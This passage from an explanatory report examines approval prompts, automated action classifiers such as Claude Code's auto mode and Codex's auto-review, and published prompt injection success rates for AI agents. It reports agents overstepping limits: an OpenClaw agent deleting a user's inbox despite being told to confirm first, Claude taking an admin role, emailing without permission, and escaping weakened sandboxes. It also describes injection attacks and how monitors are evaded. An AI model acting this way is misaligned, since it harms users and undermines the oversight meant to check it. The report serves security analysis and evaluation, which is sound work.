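This is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, and differences between the two studies help explain the gap. Yan described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the data involved. The session took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the requests were overreach, so people had reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among dozens of good ones. Overreach is also easier to recognize than an attack, because people know whether they asked for a lounge pass.

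Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. In a second group, a model screened the actions and showed each participant only ten, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreaches. A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They saw about 11 prompts on average and blocked only about 40% of the overreaches.

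The rules failed mostly because people left the decisions for later. Given a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never", they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were prompted about. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

The sessions may have been too short for prompt fatigue to set in, and Yan added participants to the third group after the random assignment. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that people will read prompts properly if they see fewer of them.

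People do much worse when someone has tampered with the agent itself. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants worked with agents on tasks such as choosing a job candidate, answering email and planning a trip. The researchers had compromised the agents, for instance by hiding an instruction in a résumé, and afterwards asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual.

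Of the people shown a single disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed something, compared with 20% of those who saw a reminder beside every response and 25% of those who got an alert that interrupted their work. Only 24% of those shown the disclaimer remembered seeing it. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the disclaimer, which is the most similar to the notice on a research preview, did much worse than the other two warnings. The interrupting alert, however, can appear only if software already suspects a problem.

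Technical experts did slightly worse than other participants in all three groups. Li and colleagues think the experts judged the quality of the agent's output but trusted its process without checking it. Participants who saw the stronger warnings and still missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterward, because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected.

Close supervision has drawbacks even when it works. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied people overseeing a browser agent, in a setup like Operator's watch mode, on websites designed to manipulate visitors. Their supervision helped avoid more of the tricks, but it narrowed their attention and added to their mental effort.

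### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, who reported the OpenClaw deletions, lost control of the agent despite being well placed to know the risks. She directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence group, according to Fortune (2026). On February 23, 2026, Yue wrote on X that she had told the agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it "speedrun deleting your inbox". She could not stop it from her phone, and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her account of running to the computer to stop it there.

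Accounts of the damage vary. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, puts the loss at more than 200 emails from Yue's primary inbox. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) refers to hundreds. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete her emails. Axios later described the loss as files from her Mac, but Yue's own post is about her inbox.

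Besides telling the agent to confirm, Yue had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in its configuration files, according to a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She allowed that she might have missed one. She thought the size of the inbox had caused the trouble by triggering context compaction, in which an agent that has run out of room for text condenses the earlier part of its record. According to Çıtak, her safety instruction disappeared in the process. This is Yue's explanation, not the result of an independent investigation.

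Habituation can't explain this case, because Yue had asked for prompts and did not get them. Her request existed only as text in the agent's record, and no separate software blocked deletions until she approved them. Yan draws the same lesson, that an instruction in ordinary language is not an enforced limit.

The agent later apologized and told Yue it would not happen again, but that promise was also only text in the record, and the next compaction could remove it.

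## When an automated check replaces the user's approval

Anthropic responded to careless approvals by adding an auto mode to Claude Code. In this mode, a second model called the classifier reviews riskier actions before they run, and the user rarely sees a prompt. Anthropic introduced the mode in March 2026 as an experiment for some of its business customers. Less than five months later, it was the normal setting for most subscribers.

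### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a research preview on the Team plan on March 24. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that an administrator had to approve the mode before anyone could use it. Anthropic described it as a "middle path" between bypass mode, which removes the checks altogether, and approving every file change and command by hand.

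Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) records auto mode's extension to the Pro plan. Auto mode became generally available on July 10, 108 days after its launch. On August 7, Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on August 14 that the change had taken effect. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once about switching.

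Until August, people had to choose auto mode. When it became the default, people who had not chosen it got it too, and most of them probably never read the announcement. But Claude Code shows them a notice with a link to the documentation the first time the new default puts them in auto mode.

Enterprise customers and companies using Claude Code through cloud providers had to opt in at first, so their administrators could review the change. By late November, recent versions started in auto mode on every plan, except in organizations with Anthropic's HIPAA configuration, where they start with manual approval.

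On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The change extended auto mode to many people who are not programmers.

### What the user sees

In Claude Code, reading files and editing most files in the project folder require no approval or review. Most other actions, such as running a command that changes something or contacting an outside service, go to the classifier first. If it finds nothing wrong, the action runs without prompting the user.

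Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next. In another case, an employee wanted read-only access to billing, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the classifier detected the mismatch.

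When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. Claude Code also shows a notification and keeps a list of recent blocks, where the user can let Claude retry an action. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the next request.

The automated check probably blocks nothing in most sessions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer profiles published by Anthropic, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block. Claude also works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

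Users can set limits in conversation. If someone types "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to send code to a shared repository, even where its ordinary rules would allow them. Permission has to be more specific. If a user tells Claude it can force-push, which overwrites a shared version of the code, the block remains unless the user also names the branch.

Anthropic warns in its current documentation that Claude Code can lose a limit set in a message if context compaction removes that message. Summer Yue thought her instruction to an OpenClaw agent had disappeared this way. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to write a deny rule, which Claude Code enforces in every mode, including bypass mode.

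Auto mode is stricter for some people than their previous setup. It sets aside the broad standing rules that many users had written to approve commands in advance, so the classifier now checks commands that used to run without review.

### How the warnings changed

| Date in 2026 | Stage | Anthropic's advice |
|---|---|---|
| March 24 | Research preview on the Team plan | "we continue to recommend using it in isolated environments" |
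| July 10 | Generally available to all users | The March advice, unchanged, below a one-line update |
| August 7 | Default announced for most plans | The mode "does not eliminate risk"; users should personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure |
| Late November | Default on every plan in recent versions | The mode "does not guarantee safety" and is no replacement "for review on sensitive operations" |

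An isolated environment protects users even when they aren't paying attention. The August advice requires the user to recognize a high-stakes task before it starts, and it covers only production infrastructure, the live systems that a company's customers rely on. It doesn't cover a hobbyist's laptop that holds tax records and saved passwords. The current documentation's broader term, "sensitive operations," would cover that laptop, but the user still has to notice the risk.

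*How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026), published the day after auto mode launched, reported that the mode's classifier had missed 17% of the dangerous actions in one test. Anthropic considered auto mode a substantial improvement for someone using bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviewed every action. It said the mode was meant for people who had been using bypass mode, and for tasks where careful review wasn't worth the trouble.

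By August, Anthropic was comparing auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts, who did badly in its study of 1,053 testers. An average user is a reasonable standard for a default, since a default should suit most people. But some users still reviewed prompts carefully, as they had in March, and the new default is worse for them unless they change it back.

Anthropic had also improved the check. The classifier now considers whether code is going to a public or a private repository, and a category of "hard denies" covers sending code or secrets outside. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic test cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. These attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. The improvements justify some relaxation since March, but they don't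 explain why the advice on isolation disappeared from the announcement that reached the most people.

Some of the customers in Vorwerck's profiles set their own limits on auto mode. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, switches out of it when he works on production systems and checks each action himself. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses it for all his coding but reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has configured it not to approve messages to other people. All three are experienced engineers who can tell which tasks could go badly wrong.

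### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two ways of working in actual use, using Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action in each session. It also graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database.

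Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action scoring 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic says the gap held at every level of severity it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm happens overall. Anthropic doesn't say what proportion of sessions it flagged in each mode, and the comparison depends on it. If it flagged 1% of sessions in both modes, serious harm of this kind would turn up in about 0.06% of manual sessions and 0.02% of auto mode sessions. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions but 3% of auto mode sessions, the rates would be about 0.06% and 0.07%, and auto mode would no longer have an advantage.

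Users also chose their mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. People like Kunsman go back to manual approval when they work on production systems, where an accident is most likely to score 7 or more. This would make manual approval look worse than it is. Session length may have the opposite effect, because an agent that runs for hours has more chances to do damage in a single session. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions or any adjustment for the type of work.

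The comparison is evidence against the fear that removing prompts would cause many serious accidents. It is much weaker evidence that a person who switches to auto mode will cut their risk by more than half.

It is also limited evidence about the apps that got the new default in October, since Anthropic notes that its data are specifically about Claude Code. An office worker asked to approve an email or a payment may judge the request better than a programmer judges a long command. The non-programmers in Yan's study, who read plain descriptions of each action, did far better than Anthropic's testers. The two studies differ in many ways, but the case for replacing the user's approval looks weaker where the user can understand the request.

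### Vague requests

The 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported in March means the classifier missed about nine of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up" about a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite its history. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

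Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on this weakness in April, during the preview. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to do things like cancel old jobs or delete outdated files in simulated systems. Many of the requests were deliberately ambiguous. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions (81.0%) that went beyond what the user had authorized, and blocked 19.8% of the authorized ones.

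Some of the unauthorized actions never reached the classifier, because Anthropic exempts edits to files in the project folder. The classifier allowed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions it reviewed. Claude completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% in bypass mode, so the check made little difference overall.

This was a stress test that placed items Claude was allowed to change next to similar ones it wasn't. Ji and colleagues emphasize that their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They tested one model on four kinds of technical work and did not test attacks. Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

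An approval prompt would be most useful when the user's instructions are vague, as they often are, because the user could stop Claude from acting on the wrong file or account. Anthropic warned in March that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was unclear. Claude Code's auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, according to its documentation. A user who starts a task in auto mode therefore has good reason to name the exact files or accounts Claude should touch.

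### The argument for a sandbox

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, was unconvinced from the beginning by protections that depend on AI and wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox with fixed rules. When auto mode became the default, he accepted that it was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But the classifier had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and he worried more about prompt injection than about accidents. A check that catches 89% of accidents prevents most of the damage, but an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

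Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, told Willison in an interview that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". In a test that Anthropic commissioned, no injections succeeded against auto mode. Willison said he would love to believe the problem was solved, but wanted more independent confirmation.

Researchers have since got harmful actions past the check. One of them, Johann Rehberger, had earlier disclosed the file-stealing flaw that later affected Cowork. He concluded that people should run unattended coding agents in a container, a virtual machine or an operating-system sandbox, restrict their network access, monitor them, and keep passwords and keys out of their reach. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agreed that a sandbox is the only safe option wherever an agent might attract an attacker.

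Anthropic apparently doesn't dispute much of this. According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the company answered Rehberger's report by describing auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier. In this account, the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with limits on outgoing traffic. That fits Anthropic's documentation, which treats the sandbox and the permission mode as separate settings that a user can combine. It is harder to reconcile with a default that gives people the convenience feature and leaves them to set up the boundary.

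Anthropic does not rely on a sandbox alone because sandboxes take work. Each new ability needs configuring, and anything that requires the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A programmer who has to download a component every few minutes will soon be tempted to turn the sandbox off. But a sandbox can also reduce the number of permission prompts, because the agent can work freely inside it. Anthropic found that its sandbox cut these prompts by 84% in internal use.

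A sandbox can't check whether an action matches what the user wanted, either. In another of Anthropic's internal incidents, Claude tried to shut down about 2,000 running units of software and delete jobs that were training AI models on hundreds of chips. An agent that needs those machines for its work would have the same access inside a sandbox, so only a check that compares the action with the request could have stopped it. The classifier therefore adds protection that a sandbox lacks, mainly against mistakes. Someone whose agent reads web pages or outside code needs the sandbox as well.

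### Codex's auto-review

In April 2026, OpenAI released a similar check for its coding agent, Codex, which runs commands in a sandbox. By default, these commands can change files in the project folder but can't use the network. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that when Codex requests an action outside these limits, a separate agent reviews the request in place of the user.

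Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI give an illustration based on the company's own use. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals and stops to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have received all 720 requests.

The reviewer approves about 99% of what it receives, slightly more than the 97% that Claude Code's users approve. In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, it refused 90.3% of the actions in which an agent had overstepped its task. It refused 99.3% of the actions caused by prompt injection in three serious categories, or 90.2% with less serious categories included. OpenAI wrote the test cases itself, and they aren't comparable with Anthropic's.

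The two companies also let their reviewers read different things. Anthropic removes the results of Claude's actions, including the text of web pages, from what its classifier receives, so that hostile text can't influence it directly. As a result, the classifier sometimes can't tell where Claude got a name or a number. OpenAI's reviewer receives such results, which gives it more context but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written.

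OpenAI's user documentation, *Auto-review*, describes the feature as "not a deterministic security guarantee". OpenAI tells users that the reviewer can make mistakes, especially in unusual or hostile situations, and that it should complement a well-designed sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees, and they disclose that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands.

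This warning resembles Anthropic's, but a Codex user who ignores it is better protected, because the sandbox limits apply to every action that the reviewer hasn't approved. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that commands can still read sensitive files elsewhere on the computer, and that a harmful change inside the project folder can take effect later, when other software uses the changed file. An approved action also goes beyond the sandbox's usual limits, so if the reviewer approves a request by mistake, neither the review nor the sandbox protects the user.

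The two products also respond differently to repeated refusals. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, whereas Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. Stopping is safer if an attacker has hijacked the agent, because a tired user might approve the action that the check kept blocking. It is also more annoying when the check is wrong, since the work stops until somebody returns. OpenAI lets a user approve one refused action for a single retry, but the automated reviewer examines it again and can still refuse.

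## What vendors publish about the risk

The percentages that Anthropic and OpenAI published for their automated reviewers are a fairly new kind of disclosure. When Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, it warned developers that Claude might obey instructions hidden in a web page, but did not estimate how often. Developers could take precautions, but they did not know whether one attack in two would succeed or one in ten thousand.

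### Operator's 31 scenarios

The 23% rate that OpenAI reported for Operator in January 2025 came from 31 prompt injection scenarios that had fooled earlier versions. The set was therefore harder than a random sample of hostile pages, but it contained only attacks that OpenAI already knew about and had worked to fix, and OpenAI expected attackers to invent others.

Written instructions to the model lowered the rate only from 62% to 47%, and OpenAI's other work on the model lowered it further, to 23%. Telling an agent to ignore suspicious text is therefore likely to give only modest protection on its own.

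OpenAI also reported that its monitoring program missed only one of 77 injection attempts but wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, or about one in 300. At that rate, roughly one in ten tasks that take 30 screens would stop unnecessarily. People who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss them.

The figures for mistakes depend more on the user. In a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. The two numbers are so close that the estimate seems to assume users catch nearly every mistake they are asked about, which later research on permission prompts makes hard to believe.

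### Counting attempts or counting targets

In Anthropic's August 2025 test, its first safeguards for Claude for Chrome cut successful attacks by about half. When Anthropic tested the same safeguards against a stronger automated attacker in November, they lowered the attack success rate only from 13.8% to 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 8.0% to 7.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Users in the pilot therefore had less protection than the August figures implied.

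Anthropic reported that 1.4% of attack attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 with its improved safeguards, but not what share of test environments the attacker broke into at least once in its 100 attempts at each. That share could be much larger. In a later browser test of the same model without safeguards, about 5% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker got through at least once in 16% of the scenarios, with only ten attempts at each.

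### OpenAI's statement on Atlas

OpenAI disclosed the risk of prompt injection in its Atlas browser but did not publish an attack success rate. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company expected to work on it for years.

The post explains that OpenAI looks for new attacks with a language model trained to act as the attacker and rewarded for success. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a record of how the agent would react, including its reasoning. The attacker revises the injection several times before finalizing it. OpenAI hides the agent's reasoning from outsiders, so its own attacker has an advantage.

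One attack that OpenAI found against the agent in its Atlas browser began with a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks like this one and released it to all Atlas users.

The example conveys the danger better than a percentage would, but it doesn't help readers compare Atlas with other browsers or show how much the update reduced successful attacks. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, who said this kind of testing catches obvious failures without changing the underlying problem. He doubted that the tradeoff made sense for everyday users.

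### One model, rates from 0% to 78.6%

In February 2026, Anthropic published much more detailed figures in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. The card separates the results by what the agent was doing, how many attempts the attacker had, and whether Anthropic's extra safeguards were on.

| Task | Attempts per target | Targets breached without extra safeguards | Targets breached with updated safeguards |
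|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Coding | 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Computer use | 1 | 17.8% | 9.7% |
| Computer use | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Browser use | 10 | 2.8% | 0.8% |

The coding and computer use rows are for Claude with extended thinking, a setting in which it reasons at length before acting. The browser row is for Claude with extended thinking off, because Anthropic reported the effect of the browser safeguards only for Claude in that mode.

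Some of the gap between activities in the table probably reflects a real difference in danger, but the attackers also differed, so the table is not a reliable ranking. Gray Swan, an AI security company, supplied the attacking software for coding and computer use, while Anthropic built its own attacker for the browser.

In computer use, Gray Swan's earlier attacker had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, even after 200 attempts. Opus 4.5 had also reached 0%, so Anthropic asked for a stronger attacker, which produced the 78.6% rate. Anthropic says the new attacker was optimized against Claude in simplified scenarios where Claude could always find the injection, and expects lower rates in real use.

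Other vendors published less at the time. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 with OpenAI's for GPT-5.2 and Google's for Gemini 3. OpenAI gave benchmark scores but did not separate them by kind of agent or show the effect of repeated attempts. Google described improvements over earlier models but gave no absolute rates. Anthropic's 78.6% is not evidence that Claude was easier to attack, though it looks alarming beside what the others published.

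### What 200 attempts add

If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, ten in a row would fail about 14% of the time (0.822^10). The attacker would therefore succeed within ten attempts about 86% of the time, and almost certainly within 200. Anthropic measured a 78.6% success rate after 200 attempts, so the attempts can't have been independent.

The likely explanation is that some targets were much easier to breach than others. Anthropic counted a target as breached if at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded. In July, it said that its computer use test had 14 cases, and 11 out of 14 is 78.6%. If so, 11 targets were breached at least once and three never were, and the safeguards lowered the number breached to eight. With only 14 targets, each one changes the result by about seven percentage points.

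Which attack success rate matters to a user depends on the attacker. Someone targeting one company can keep trying and learn from each failure, so the success rate over many attempts is the relevant one. A criminal who hides text on a popular page may get only one attempt at each visitor's agent, but can reach many agents at once. With the updated safeguards, 0.08% of individual attempts succeeded in the browser test. If 100,000 agents read a page carrying an attack with that success rate, it would succeed against about 80 of them.

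In the browser tests, the updated safeguards let slightly more attacks through than the previous ones did. With Opus 4.6, attackers breached three of the 389 scenarios (0.77%) instead of one (0.26%). That difference could be chance, but the rate also rose for the two older models that Anthropic tested. Anthropic said, accurately, that Opus 4.6 with the new safeguards outperformed Opus 4.5 with the old ones, but in doing so it credited the safeguards with some of the model's improvement. The new safeguards also had a false alarm rate 15 times lower in real traffic, which may well be worth two extra breaches in 389 scenarios.

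### Rates from different months

When Opus 4.5 came out, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. In February, Anthropic reported a 16.5% success rate within 100 attempts for the same model, on what appears to be the same benchmark.

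The earlier model's attack success rate fell from 63% to 16.5% without any change to the model. Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors, and Anthropic had stopped counting attacks by a malicious user, leaving only attacks hidden in outside content. Comparing the original 63% with the 14.8% for Opus 4.6 therefore overstates the improvement, since the like-for-like change was from 16.5% to 14.8%. With extended thinking on, Opus 4.6 did worse, at 21.7%. Anthropic could not investigate why, because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios secret from it.

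Anthropic has since retired that benchmark because its models were scoring near the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) uses a new one with 28 scenarios, built with Gray Swan, the British and US governments' AI testing institutes and other developers. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Among other companies' models, the lowest rate was 16.5%, for Muse Spark, the Meta model behind the Muse agent. The Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while the others ran as their vendors offer them to developers. The test did not include Meta's Sentinel, which checks what Muse does, so the Muse Spark figure applies to the model and not the consumer product.

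The coding results, by contrast, got worse. Opus 4.6 had a perfect score in February, but in July the newer Opus 4.8 fell for at least one attack in 23 of 40 scenarios. The change was probably due more to a stronger attacker than to a weaker model. When no attack succeeds in one of these tests, the vendor often needs a harder one.

### No successes in 720 attempts

The best-known report of no successful attacks came from a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful only if it caused something that would have been irreversible outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts worked against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. In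 Codex's auto-review mode, 42 attempts (5.83%) worked against GPT-5.6 Sol.

A result of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If these attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing 720 independent attempts fail in a row. Statisticians commonly use 5% as a cutoff, so the test can rule out rates much above 0.4%. Dividing three by the number of independent trials gives approximately the same limit.

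The trials may not have been independent, though. If a model that resists a hidden instruction once nearly always resists it again, the other nine runs of that scenario add almost no information. The test would then effectively contain 72 trials instead of 720, and the limit would be three divided by 72, or about 4%. The true limit lies between the two. In the February results, some targets seem to have withstood 200 attempts while others failed, which is a reason to think the true limit is closer to the higher one. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones Trajectory Labs wrote.

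In the July system card, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% per scenario. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took the result as a sign that the problem might be over.

The Trajectory Labs test is also weak evidence about auto mode itself. In bypass mode, without auto mode, the average attack success rate for the Claude models was already 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the automated check had almost nothing to catch. The browser scenarios are better evidence that the check works. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 81 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards and in one with auto mode on. Auto-review clearly helped OpenAI's model too. Without it, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded.

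Several details complicate the comparison between the companies:

- Trajectory Labs' attacks were optimized against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7. This could have made them more effective against Claude's newer models, or less effective if Anthropic had since trained those models to resist similar attacks.
- OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.
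- The 42 successes against Codex could have come from as few as five scenarios.
- Both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the test left out the protections in the companies' own browser extensions.

Claude also led in the benchmark that Gray Swan built with the government institutes, so its lead is probably real, though the exact size is much less certain.

### Who chooses the test

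Anthropic paid for the Trajectory Labs study, which compared its product with a rival's, while it was arguing that users should accept auto mode. Keeping the scenarios secret from Anthropic removed one obvious way to bias the result, but a vendor can still choose which tests to run, who runs them, the settings and when to publish.

Anthropic (2026) wrote in a March submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that agent security was improving but that there was "no agreed-upon way to measure by how much". The company asked the government to develop standard methods, partly so that banks, hospitals and other regulated organizations could judge the risk in their own work.

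According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's newest models more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic said this made their behavior in real use harder to predict. A model that suspects a test might handle a strange email more carefully than it would in real use, whichever contractor runs the test.

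### What the tests leave out

In the July browser test, Anthropic compared Cowork with no safeguards to Cowork in auto mode, which scans incoming content for injections and automatically checks each action. Nobody uses it without safeguards, because the scanning is always on. The table has no figure for Cowork with scanning but without the automated check, which is the setting people use when they follow Anthropic's advice to approve sensitive actions manually.

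The tests also focus on harmful actions. Trajectory Labs and the benchmark with 28 scenarios both tested for irreversible harm, so an injection that only persuaded an agent to recommend the wrong apartment or leave a complaint out of a summary would not count as a success in either.

Some attacks take longer than a single test. Anthropic warned NIST that an attacker could plant misleading content for an agent to save in its memory and use much later. By then, the content would already be past the checks on incoming text, and the agent's action would look like normal reasoning from trusted information. This matters most for always-on agents, which are designed to retain information.

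Vendors publish less about agents' own mistakes than about attacks. In February, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was at times too eager and in rare instances had sent emails without permission in order to finish a task. Instructions reduced this when the model was writing code but not when it was operating a computer through the screen. This may matter more to a subscriber than the attack rates, because telling the agent to be careful may not work.

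More recently, Anthropic tested whether its models would break out of a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the roughly 1,800 scenarios could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, an earlier version. This is progress on overstepping, but the test doesn't measure how often Cowork will misunderstand a request to tidy a folder.

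### A known flaw in a new product

Attack success rates mostly measure how often an attacker can fool a model. They don't show which weaknesses a vendor already knows about, such as the file-stealing flaw that PromptArmor demonstrated in Cowork in January 2026. Johann Rehberger had already reported the same flaw in the Claude chat product to Anthropic.

The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports Anthropic's response only through PromptArmor, which said the company had acknowledged Rehberger's report but had not fixed the problem. PromptArmor first demonstrated the attack on Claude Haiku, the weakest model, and then showed that it could also work on Opus 4.5, the strongest at the time.

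This attack differs from the vulnerability that Anthropic measured in its February system card, though VentureBeat later treated them as the same. The system card measures how often hostile text can manipulate Claude, while the attack PromptArmor found relied on a gap in the barrier meant to keep a user's files from leaving. A better model would make the gap harder to exploit, but only a change to the barrier could close it.

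Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the vendor time to fix it, since publishing it early would help attackers. So Anthropic had a good reason not to describe the problem on Cowork's help page. It had less reason to release a new product with the same gap and invite people to connect their folders to it, when it could have fixed the barrier first or left file access out of the first version. Its general warning about prompt injection was accurate but omitted that one way of stealing users' files was already known to work.

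In its submission to NIST two months later, Anthropic said it usually releases products in constrained settings, learns from real use and expands carefully, and gave Claude in Chrome as its example. Cowork would have been a much weaker example, because Anthropic expanded it to every paying customer with a Mac in 11 days.

### Most agents come with no figures

Anthropic and OpenAI publish more about the risk than most vendors. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Leon Staufer and colleagues, documents 30 leading agents as of December 31, 2025. The researchers recorded 45 kinds of information about each, using only public sources, and gave the companies four weeks to correct errors.

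The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results and 23 had no public information about testing by outsiders. Of the 13 agents that worked with the highest levels of independence, only four had published safety tests of the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* adds that known security incidents or concerns had been made public for only five agents.

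These counts measure disclosure, so some companies that disclosed nothing may still test thoroughly. The index also predates Cowork, Muse and Dots. However, the counts are consistent with Stanford HAI's wider *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which found that companies became less open about their main AI models in 2025, after becoming more open the year before.

Most of the 30 agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a smaller company can point to the model's system card as evidence that its agent is safe. The University of Cambridge quotes a criticism that developers discuss the underlying model and say little about the agent. Anthropic's results support this criticism. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in either 81 of 129 scenarios or only one, depending on the safeguards around it, and a company that builds an agent on the model may not have the more effective ones.

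### Incident reports and a withheld model

New state laws require AI developers to report some safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, effective January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

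Both laws target catastrophic risks, so they almost certainly wouldn't cover an agent that leaks one family's bank statements. Ordinary security rules may not cover agents' mistakes either. Anthropic pointed out to NIST that the usual US definition of a cybersecurity incident requires someone to act "without lawful authority". An agent that deletes the wrong emails is using access its owner gave it. Anthropic wanted NIST to develop terms for such cases, since nobody can count them consistently without a shared definition.

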